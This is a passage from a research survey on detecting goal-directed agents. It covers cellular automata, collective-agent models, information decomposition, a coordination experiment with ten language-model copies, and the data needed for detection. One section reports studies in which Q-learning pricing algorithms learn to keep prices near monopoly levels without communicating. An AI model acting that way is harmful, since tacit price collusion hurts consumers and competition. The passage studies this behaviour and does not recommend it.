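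Their point about interaction is stronger. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese and each can see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each mouse depends on what it expects of the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. A measure that treats everything around one mouse as a passive environment will miss this mutual dependence.

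Rajcic and Søgaard therefore propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many interacting agents. Researchers would vary the conditions and look for features such as persistence, without first defining a goal or assuming that it exists inside an agent. Such simulations provide better evidence, but someone still has to decide what counts as an agent before they begin, and an observer who looks for persistence has to decide what is supposed to persist. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

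### Which parts of the dispute could evidence settle?

The best reply to the sceptics comes from Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern can need an observer to notice it without being the observer's invention. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett considers a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

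Gliders pass this test easily. Simulating a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for 400 steps takes 400 million cell updates, but an observer can predict where a lone glider will end up by moving it 100 cells along its diagonal. The shortcut works for anyone who uses it, although stray debris can spoil the prediction. Dennett extends this to goals by imagining a chess computer built in Life. An observer who knows chess could often predict the computer's next move by looking for a good one, without calculating what trillions of cells will do.

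Shalizi and Crutchfield share Dennett's view of patterns and argue that computational mechanics can make it quantitative. An analyst can measure how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model, but this does not always identify a single best model. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that either is wrong.

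So the dispute is only partly about facts. Experiments can show how much a proposed boundary leaks, what a candidate does after an intervention, and which of two descriptions predicts better for its length. For the lamp device, they would show that the lamp is dark for at most one step after someone crosses the wires. If a clock that alternates between 0 and 1 replaced the device, the lamp would be dark half the time under either wiring. Observers who disagree about the word "agent" must still accept that difference. Experiments cannot decide whether the eater that regrows is the same eater, whether a stored setting is part of a rule, or how many errors to accept in exchange for a simpler description.

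Some recent work builds this division into its methods. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale and the time horizon as part of the experimental set-up and then measures the effects of interventions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) compares claims about agents only when the observers have made matching choices. Virgo and colleagues suggest going further by studying every possible boundary and goal, or by scoring the alternatives numerically.

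A detector should report the boundary it used along with its verdict, and check whether other reasonable boundaries give the same result. If a pattern counts as an agent only within one hand-picked boundary, the verdict is suspect because the analyst could have chosen that boundary after seeing the recording, just as they could have written a goal to fit it.

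## When do many interacting algorithms count as one goal-directed system?

An observer can also draw a boundary around several systems that are already agents. People do this when they say that a company wants more customers or a country wants cheaper oil. The group may have no leader and its members may want different things, so an observer needs a way to tell whether a single goal explains the group's behaviour or is only a figure of speech. Researchers have tried to find out by building causal models of groups, measuring the information that members carry jointly, and disturbing one member to see how the others react.

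### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational agent in the group's place, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. The analyst needs a detailed model of the members, a simple model of the group, and a way to translate values and interventions from one to the other. The simple model is valid if these two procedures always give the same probabilities:

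- intervene in the detailed model, then translate the result
- translate the intervention, then carry it out in the simple model

Their main example is an actor-critic algorithm, a common design in which a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which leads to a state of the world and then perhaps to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither tries to get the reward itself.

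Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 20% and to state 0 otherwise, while action 1 leads to state 1 with a probability of 70%. An accurate critic then gives these scores:

| Chance of reward in state 0 | Chance of reward in state 1 | Critic's score for action 0 | Critic's score for action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0 |

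When an experimenter moves the reward to the other state, the pair changes its action. A single agent seeking the reward would make the same choice in each row. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is valid. The model explains why the pair reliably influences the state, even though a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram finds that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to do so.

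The proof assumes that both members have finished learning and are responding optimally. It also covers only interventions that have a counterpart in the one-agent model, which has no critic. If someone installed a critic that always preferred action 0, the pair would stop pursuing the reward, and the one-agent model could not represent this change. Anyone who claims that a group is a collective agent should therefore list the interventions the claim covers.

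Sharing a goal is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for members to form one agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both players are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The one-agent model is therefore not valid, because it predicts only one of the two outcomes the players can settle on. It becomes valid if each player chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

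### When a group cannot be an agent

Any group trivially counts as an agent with a constant goal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least two settings of its surroundings. They prove that no such agent can appear in the simple model under these conditions:

- Every intervention in the simple model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.
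- The parts that make up the supposed agent have fixed rules, which stay the same whatever happens to the rules elsewhere.
- The simple model keeps every distinction between the inputs to those parts.

The idea behind the proof is that parts with fixed rules respond to the same inputs in the same way everywhere, so the group does too.

The condition on inputs is necessary because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a switch turns on only when a sensor reads 3, but an observer records both 2 and 3 as "high". The switch will usually turn on at high readings where most of them are 3s and stay off where most are 2s, so the observer would think its rule had changed.

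The cells in the self-sorting rows described earlier have fixed rules, so a row of them cannot be a non-trivial agent in any model that meets the other conditions. But the proposition is less useful for large groups, because people usually describe a large group as one agent to leave out detail. For example, the proposition does not rule out a learning computer built in the Game of Life if the observer's description leaves out the contents of the computer's memory.

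### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from the country's own pollution *q* but loses from the world total *Q*:

citizen's utility = *a q* − *b q*² − *d Q*²

The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The interventions reduce *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same form but its own values *A*, *B* and *D*.

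The team trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to work out how each one changed the countries' preferences, then tested the resulting predictions on 500 more. The baseline was a prediction that pollution would stay as it was before the intervention. The errors are summed over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Error of one-agent-per-country model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
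| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form, so each country is exactly an agent by construction. The small error in the first row comes only from fitting the model.

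Median voting has no such guarantee, so its result looks more informative. But the model is too flexible for a low error to mean much. If each country chooses its best level given the others' choices, its pollution is

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*, where α = *A*/*B* and δ = *D*/*B*

The team estimated δ separately and used the network to set each country's α from the changes to all 1,000 citizens. Setting α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*) for each country reproduces any five pollution levels exactly, so the low error shows that pollution responds predictably to the interventions, but not that countries behave like agents. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, or compare the model with one that contains no agents.

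The failure under a random dictator is also hard to interpret. This rule picks one citizen from each country at random and follows that citizen's preferences. Each choice serves a clear goal, but the goal depends on who is picked. No model that predicts a single level per country can account for the random pick, so the baseline's error is also very large.

### Information that only the group carries

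Another approach starts from the statistics of the parts and needs no proposed goal. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several sources carry about a target. With two sources there are four pieces: redundant information, which either source provides alone; information unique to each source; and synergy, which only the two together provide. They fit together like this:

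information from source 1 = redundant + unique to 1

information from source 2 = redundant + unique to 2

information from both = redundant + unique to 1 + unique to 2 + synergy

The three quantities on the left can be measured, but the right side has four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of them separately. A common choice is to set the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts.

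Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, give an example that needs no such choice in its simplest case. Take two random bits and call the pair even if the bits match and odd if they differ. At each step, a rule replaces the pair with a random pair of the same parity:

```
00 or 11  ->  00 or 11, with equal probability
01 or 10  ->  01 or 10, with equal probability
```

An observer who sees that the first bit is 0 knows that the pair is 00 or 01. One has even parity and the other has odd parity, so all four pairs remain equally likely at the next step, and the first bit provides no information about it. The same is true of the second bit. An observer who sees both bits can rule out two of the four next pairs, which is log₂(4/2) = 1 bit of information. Since neither bit is informative alone, the redundant and unique information are both zero, and all of the information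 is synergy.

The pair has no goal. If someone flips one bit, the parity changes, and the rule then preserves the new parity instead of restoring the old one.

Synergy can even be lower for a rule with a target than for one without. Suppose the rule is changed to replace every pair with 00 or 11 at random. The pair then has even parity one step after any start or disturbance, so it is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. But its present state gives no information about its next state, so there is no information to decompose and the synergy is 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for the original rule, which has no target.

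Synergy can still help an analyst decide where to look. Rosas and colleagues call a feature of a whole system emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that the separate parts do not. They prove that a system has some emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about its future. The analyst can therefore learn that such a feature exists before knowing what it is.

Like judgments about agency, the result depends on which variables the analyst records. If the analyst instead recorded the parity and the first bit, the parity alone would predict its own future and the synergy would disappear.

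Researchers also disagree about whether the decomposition is consistent for more than two sources. Suppose two bits are random and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. The three contain only two bits of information in total, since any two determine the third. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) describes an argument that the usual rules nevertheless imply three separate one-bit synergies among them. The paper proposes resolving this by giving up distributivity, a rule that ordinary sets obey.

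### Ten language models guess a number

Riedl (2025) used these measures in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether a group of language models was more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

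The game is hard because sensible players tend to do the same thing. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents repeatedly guess the middle of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140, and then they are stuck. To reach 137, seven agents have to guess 14 while three guess 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and some advice, which was to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a job and a personality. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

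Groups coordinated differently across the three conditions, though their success rates did not differ significantly. Agents given personas differed more consistently from one another, and this effect was stronger when they were also told to think about the others (the theory-of-mind condition). The guesses of three agents, taken together, clearly helped predict the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind condition. Those three guesses were no more informative than the best pair among them, so this was not a sign of complicated teamwork.

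The evidence for synergy is less clear. One test compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well each agent individually predicts that value, summed over the agents. Pooled over all groups, the result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce.

Another test measures synergy between pairs of agents. Its result depends on what the analyst subtracts as ordinary behaviour. These are the p-values from a version that sorts guesses into three bins, where a low value is evidence of synergy:

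| Condition | After removing steady trends over time | After removing what independent range-halving would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two columns lead to opposite conclusions. Riedl prefers the right-hand column because it removes behaviour that needs no coordination. This is a good reason, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of many such tests is modest support for the claim that only the theory-of-mind groups were truly complementary.

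Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who work toward the same end and also do different things. The coordination may have been emergent, but the experiment does not show a group acquiring a goal, because every agent's instructions included the sentence "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number."

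In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas argue for applying the same standard across AI research. They complain that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for several different things, from interactions inside a neural network to teams that outperform their members, so nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

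One example is attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different words. Pairs of heads in a model's middle layers carry more synergy, while those in the early and late layers carry more redundancy. Disabling the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks, which makes the example stronger than a statistical pattern alone.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy, and that some of the properties researchers want from that definition are incompatible. They recommend checking whether a result holds under other reasonable choices. Their proposal would make claims about emergence easier to test, but it is not enough to detect goals, because two random bits would pass it if the outcome of interest were their parity.

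### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Price-setting algorithms are a better test case for undesigned group goals because each one is designed to pursue only its own profit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two competing firms, each with an algorithm that chose among 15 prices. The algorithms saw both firms' previous prices but could not communicate.

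Both used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit *Q* for each price in each situation. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just tried:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95. Each of the two previous prices can take 15 values, which gives 15² = 225 situations, so each table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The algorithms tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

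Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what the firms would earn as a monopoly. The algorithms typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, which gave future profits much less weight, the figure dropped to 0.16. Profits were also close to competitive when the algorithms had no memory of past prices. This suggests that the high prices depended on what each algorithm had learned about how the other would react.

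To study those reactions, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, and both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting algorithm lost more from this response than it gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating.

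Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed the pattern. They then switched off learning and ran further tests, which cast doubt on the interpretation:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one algorithm to cut its price | The rival lowers its price in 1,013 pairs. |
| Force one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival lowers its price in 960 pairs. |
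| Start from each of the 225 situations | In 914 pairs, every start leads to the same final prices or cycle of prices. |
| Calculate the best possible way to exploit the partner | It raises profit by 17.5% on average. |
| Match each algorithm with a stranger from another run | The price index falls from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. |

An algorithm that punished only cheating would not respond the same way to a price rise and a price cut. And if every situation leads back to the same prices, the return after an undercut is not specific evidence of forgiveness. Calvano and colleagues had already noticed that most of their pairs of algorithms returned to the same prices from any starting point, but took this as evidence that the algorithms were restoring cooperation.

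Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have the stronger case on deterrence. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, but a cleverer plan was usually profitable, so the threat of punishment cannot have made high prices the best choice. They conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms stop experimenting before they find such a plan. Their case is weaker on the price war, because a single end point explains why prices return but not why they first fall.

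Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed number of steps. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the best plan still raised profit by 10.4%.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used modern actor-critic algorithms that can choose any price within a range. They could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, whereas the Q-learning algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands. In 36% of simulations, punishment made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, the gain from deviating was usually only hundredths of a percent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can persist without any punishment, so a test for retaliation can miss them.

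### A shared goal or two separate ones?

An experiment by Calvano and colleagues with unequal costs is evidence against treating the pricing algorithms as one agent that maximises the firms' combined profit, although their high prices look like the work of one. Such an agent would have the lower-cost firm sell more and the other sell less. The algorithms' prices instead gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gains. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the profit measure fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

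A collective agent might have another goal, such as a weighted mixture of the two profits, but an analyst would have to fix the weights in advance and use them to predict what happens at new costs.

The collapse after a change of partner shows that neither algorithm has a general policy of cooperation. The original pair could still have been a collective agent, since a group can have a goal that none of its members has alone. The proposition about fixed rules gives a stronger reason to doubt that it was. Once learning stops, each algorithm is an unchanging table, so a model that includes all the prices cannot contain a non-trivial agent made from the pair.

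Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners and let them keep learning, profits fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The pairs had reached a similar outcome by a new route. This evidence fits two individual goals better than a shared one, because two learners that each pursue their own profit had produced high prices in the first place, and the same process can explain the recovery.

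### What each kind of evidence rules out

The approaches in this section exclude different explanations, and each leaves at least one important alternative:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A one-agent model predicts the effects of interventions | The group's responses do not fit the proposed goal. | The model may be flexible enough to fit any response, as with the five countries. |
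| The parts carry synergy about the future | Each part's separate information accounts for everything the group predicts. | The group may have no target, like the two random bits. |
| The group returns to its old behaviour after a disturbance | The old behaviour was an accident of the starting point. | The system may return from everywhere without responding to what the disturbance meant. |

The one-agent model comes closest to testing for a collective goal, provided that it is compared with a serious alternative. For the pricing algorithms, an experimenter could change the firms' costs, let the algorithms learn again, and compare how well two models predict the new prices. The one-agent model would have a fixed joint goal, and the alternative would have two agents that each pursue their own profit. If the one-agent model predicted prices better at costs not used to choose its goal, that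 would be good evidence of a collective agent that nobody designed.

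## How much data and computation does detection need?

Someone searching a raw recording for an unknown agent must first find structure in it. The data and computation this takes depend mainly on how many different histories the recording can contain. An experimenter testing two pricing algorithms for a joint goal can skip this step, because they already know where the candidate agent is and what it can do.

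### Counting light cones

In a one-dimensional automaton where influence travels one cell per step, a past light cone of depth *h* has one cell in the present, three a step earlier, five before that, and so on:

1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2*h* + 1) = (*h* + 1)²

If each cell holds 0 or 1, there are up to 2^((*h*+1)²) different light cones. All of them can occur if the data are noisy or if the recording leaves out something that affects the cells. If the rule is deterministic and the analyst sees every cell, the 2*h* + 1 cells in the earliest row fix the rest, so there are at most 2^(2*h*+1). The averages below assume that all possible light cones are equally common:

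| Depth | Cells | Light cones, noisy data | Average occurrences per million points | Light cones, complete data | Average occurrences per million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 512 | 1,953 | 32 | 31,250 |
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 | 15 | 128 | 7,813 |
| 4 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 | 512 | 1,953 |

Suppose a future follows past A 50% of the time and past B 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 390 occurrences of each past. If the probabilities were 50% and 51%, the analyst would need about 39,000 of each. Collecting 390 occurrences of every noisy light cone of depth 4 would take 13 billion points, or a row of 1,000 cells recorded for 13 million steps.

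Light cones are rarely equally common, however. A few recur constantly in a regular domain, so an analyst can learn the background from a short recording. The rare ones tend to come from places where something unusual is happening, which is where an agent might be. The same test requires 390 million points for a light cone that occurs once per million points.

The numbers grow faster in two dimensions. A light cone of depth 3 in the Game of Life has 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84 cells. Even with complete data, the 49 cells of its earliest layer can be filled in 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) ways. Mostly empty boards contain far fewer of these patterns, but an analyst can't count on seeing the interesting ones twice.

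### From climate data to hurricanes

Grouping similar light cones into clusters removes the need for exact repeats. In the largest run of their DisCo software, Rupe and colleagues started with 580 GB of simulated climate data. Each point needed a past and a future light cone of 84 numbers each, so the data grew to 89.5 TB. They used 1,024 nodes (separate computers working together) of a supercomputer to sort about 70 billion light cones into eight clusters, and the whole analysis took 6.6 minutes.

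Computing power was therefore not the main obstacle. The team's published climate map, which used 16 clusters of past light cones instead of eight, showed traces of cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air). But the team could not yet use the map to mark out individual weather events. They had given the software only water vapour data, and their light cones reached back just nine hours, too short to capture much of a hurricane's rotation.

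Smaller data sets gave clearer results. For a simulation of turbulence, the team used past light cones 14 steps deep, each containing 4,495 numbers. Local causal states picked out the vortices, including some possible ones that two specialised methods had both missed. Physicists have no agreed definition of a vortex, so nobody can check the methods against a correct answer. In video of Jupiter, the states traced the edges of the cloud bands and a chain of small storms but captured the Great Red Spot less cleanly.

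*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that researchers have since used local causal states to identify and track individual hurricanes and atmospheric rivers in high-resolution climate data. This is close to a detector's first task, finding persistent structures that nobody has labelled.

Clustering can hide rare patterns. Even with 16 clusters of pasts, the entire atmosphere has at most 16 local causal states, so an unusual pattern must share a state with much more common ones. Using more clusters would separate it but leave fewer examples in each. Rupe and colleagues ran into both problems with DBSCAN, the clustering method that sets the number of clusters itself. On the climate data, it usually put most points into one cluster or labeled them as noise. Other settings produced about a thousand clusters, most with only a few light cones.

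### How long must a recording be?

*Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* argues that the light-cone method converges on the correct states as data accumulate, provided that the analyst knows how the cells are connected, how fast influence can travel and how deep the light cones must be. Underestimating the speed or depth loses information, according to the paper. Its claim that overestimating them does no real harm holds with unlimited data, but in a noisy recording of a million points, going from depth 3 to depth 4 cuts the average number of times each possible light-cone pattern occurs from 15 to 0.03. The paper gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how long to record.

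More is known about single time series. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2002), in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, describe Causal State Splitting Reconstruction, or CSSR. It starts with one state, considers longer and longer histories, and splits off those that give significantly different probabilities for the next symbol. They prove that the chance of inferring the wrong states falls exponentially as the recording grows, under three assumptions:

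- The process is stationary.
- It has finitely many causal states.
- An observer can identify each state from some history of finite length.

The estimated probabilities improve more slowly. Their typical error is proportional to 1/√*N* for a recording of *N* symbols, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

In tests on the even process, where 1s come only in blocks of even length, CSSR never found the correct two-state machine from 100 symbols and did so only sporadically from 1,000. In a worked example with 10,000 symbols, it first produced four states, then discarded two that the process never returns to after its first 0. The remaining machine was correct, and its two probabilities of 1/2 were estimated as 0.497 and 0.503. Recovering even a noiseless two-state machine can therefore take thousands of observations.

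An analyst cannot make up for a short recording by looking further back. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the longest usable history grows only as the logarithm of the amount of data. For a process with entropy rate *h*, the limit is about

longest usable history = log₂ *N* / *h*

The even process has an entropy rate of 2/3 bit per symbol, which limits history length to about 10 symbols for a recording of 100 symbols, 20 for 10,000 and 30 for a million. The formula describes very long recordings, so safe lengths in practice are shorter. If the histories are too long for the data, CSSR tends to produce false states. Long histories can also be slow to process. The worst-case running time for binary data grows as 2^(2*L*+1) for histories of length *L*, although the actual time is usually much shorter.

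Crutchfield, who helped to develop CSSR, now avoids it. In his history of the field, he says that it often produces more and more states as it receives more data. He blames the step that makes each state and symbol lead to a single next state, which can increase the number of states exponentially. His complaint need not contradict the proof, since a real source may violate the proof's assumptions. He recommends Bayesian structural inference, which starts with a list of candidate machines and calculates the probability that each one produced the data. It works even with very small data sets, but it can only choose from the list, and someone looking for an undesigned agent may not know which machines to include.

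### Endless states and changing rules

Many processes have infinitely many causal states. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) notes that the set of states can even form a fractal. The coin in a closed box described earlier has infinitely many states because every additional reading of 1 changes the forecast slightly.

An algorithm with a limited history will miss some of these states, but this often has little effect on prediction. Distinguishing the box's forecast after three 1s in a row (0.899) from its limit (0.9) would take more than a million examples of each case and barely improve predictions. Missing states affects the statistical complexity more, because that measure includes the memory required for every one of these tiny distinctions. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* describes a newer method that its authors believe is the first practical one for nearly any type of data.

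Learning is a more serious problem because it breaks the assumption of stationarity. Crutchfield (2006) observes in *The Dynamics of Learning and the Emergence of Distributed Adaptation* that agents learning on their own have to work with limited, noisy and non-stationary data. An analyst watching such an agent has the same difficulty, since the agent's behaviour changes as it learns.

Suppose a learner copies a random binary signal for 1,000 steps, then outputs the opposite for the next 1,000 because copying is no longer rewarded. In the pooled counts, 0 and 1 follow each signal value about equally often, as if the learner had ignored the signal. Splitting the recording at the switch would reveal both rules, but the analyst has to find the switch and then estimate each rule from half the data.

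Shalizi and colleagues pool data only across space when they study cellular automata. This doesn't help with a lone learner, which has no identical neighbours. In a simulation, an analyst can instead run thousands of copies and compare them at the same stage of learning, but a natural system usually provides only one run.

### Three records of radio bursts

A recent study in astronomy gives a good idea of what is possible with little data. In *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, Tom Kimpson and Joseph O'Leary used CSSR on three sources of brief radio flashes. In their main analysis, they sorted the waiting times between bursts into four equally common categories and considered histories of up to five waiting times:

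| Source | Waiting times | Statistical complexity (bits) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRB 20121102A | 1,613 | 1.116 | 0.005 |
| FRB 20201124A | 877 | 0.986 | 0.009 |
| FRB 20220912A | 193 | 0 | 0.160 |

Each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories can be followed by any of four categories, which makes 4,096 combinations. Even the longest record averages only about 0.4 examples per combination, but the chi-squared test that CSSR used needs at least a few. Kimpson and O'Leary therefore shuffled each record 1,000 times and ran the same analysis on every copy. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled copies that scored at least as high as the real record.

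Shuffling destroys any memory in the order of the waiting times, so a perfect method would have given every shuffled copy a complexity of 0. For the two longer records, the copies averaged about 0.1 bits, and some scored 0.7 or 0.8. Without the copies for comparison, an analyst could easily have mistaken a false state for a real one.

The evidence for memory in these two sources is fairly good, but the bit of memory seems to reflect how active a source was during an observing session. There is no solid evidence that one burst influences the next. Simpler correlation tests also found structure in both sources, although the p-values rise to 0.054 after the strictest correction for the number of tests. However, Kimpson and O'Leary had joined waiting times from separate sessions. When they excluded histories that crossed from one session to the next, the complexity of FRB 20121102A fell to zero.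 FRB 20201124A kept its score, but further tests traced this to differences in activity between its four sessions.

The finding of zero memory for the remaining source is ambiguous because its telescope could watch for only 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The other sources' memory also disappeared when the researchers cut their sessions to a similar length. In simulations of a clean two-state process with at least 200 waiting times, the test missed real memory in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

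### Why goals cost more than structure

Goals add another cost because corrective behaviour appears only when something goes wrong. Suppose a device usually keeps a lamp lit, and something puts the lamp out once every 10,000 steps. An analyst wants to know whether the device relights the lamp 90% of the time or whether the lamp comes back on by luck half the time. If the device really does relight it 90% of the time, each disturbance provides an average of

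1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

of evidence for that explanation. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require about 10 bits, or 19 disturbances, which would take 190,000 steps to observe. A few hundred steps would have been enough to learn that the lamp is normally lit. The wait is even longer for a device that prevents most disturbances in the first place, so a very successful controller can leave almost no record of correcting anything.

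Many disturbances are also uninformative, either because they have no effect and leave the candidate nothing to correct, or because they destroy it and show only that it is fragile. Going by Randall Beer's results for the Life glider, someone who filled the 24 cells around it at random would need about 230 attempts before even the sturdier of its two shapes survived one step.

An experimenter who can intervene could put out the lamp 19 times in a row instead of waiting for accidents. The difficulty is choosing which interventions to make. In a 10-by-10 patch of cells, the experimenter could change any of 100 single cells, 4,950 pairs or 161,700 groups of three at any step. Beer's exhaustive test took 16.8 million trials. The next ring around the glider adds 32 cells, so a similar test of every influence over two steps would take 2⁵⁶ trials, or about 70 million billion.

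The procedure that Kenton and colleagues propose for discovering agents also needs exponentially more experiments as variables are added. Their mouse on ice has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms. To rule out every possible causal arrow, an experimenter must observe each of the six variables under every combination of settings for the other five. With only two settings per variable, that takes 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. A system with ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms would need 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million. Many of these experiments would also have to run until the candidate agent had finished learning, which typically took the Q-learning pricing algorithms hundreds of thousands of periods. A good map of the system's structure saves the most work here, because knowing in advance that most variables cannot affect one another would greatly reduce the number of experiments.

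The number of candidate goals also grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. If a system can end in any of ten outcomes, there are 1,022 sets of outcomes that could be its target, leaving out the empty set and the set of all ten. If an analyst tested each one at the 5% level, about 51 would pass by chance even if the system had no goal.

Guarding against such accidents takes little extra data. In the lamp example, choosing among 1,022 explanations instead of one requires about 10 more bits of evidence, or another 19 disturbances, provided that the wrong explanations do no better than chance. Goals that predict the same behavior are harder to tell apart. The device might be keeping its lamp lit or keeping the room bright, and putting out the lamp a thousand times would not show which. The experimenter would need a different test, such as bringing in a second lamp.

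### Questions that no data can settle

No general method can answer certain questions about a cellular automaton's long-run behaviour, even given the rule and unlimited data. These questions concern the automaton's limit set, which contains every configuration that can still occur after any number of steps. If a rule turns every cell to 0, its limit set contains only the row of all 0s. The limit set of Rule 90 on an endless row contains every configuration, because every configuration has a predecessor.

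In 1994 the mathematician Jarkko Kari proved that every non-trivial property of the limit sets of cellular automata is undecidable. That is, if some limit sets have a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly determine for every cellular automaton whether its limit set has that property.

One of these properties is having only a single configuration in the limit set, which means that every start leads to the same final state. By the theorem, no general procedure can recognise even this simple kind of convergence in every automaton. It is an extreme case of what Alex Flint calls an optimizing system, in which the basin includes every configuration and the target is just one. A recording is not enough to decide the question either, because it covers a limited number of starts and steps. The answer can still be found for particular rules, as the two examples above show.

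Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further and argues that any truly autonomous system must raise undecidable questions about its future. The argument is weak. Azadi claims that an autonomous agent with arbitrary goals must be able to simulate a general-purpose computer, but the paper's definition of autonomy does not guarantee that the agent has enough internal states to do so. Azadi also accepts that questions about finite-state systems are decidable, and a device with a few states can still correct its errors. Undecidability would be a poor sign of agency in any case, because Rule 110 can perform any computation but has no goals.

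Kari's theorem does not apply to questions with a fixed time limit. Under a nearest-neighbour rule, a cell's value after ten steps depends on the starting values of only 21 cells. By checking all 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations of 0s and 1s in those cells, an analyst can determine whether the cell will be 0 at step ten for every starting pattern, even on an infinite row.

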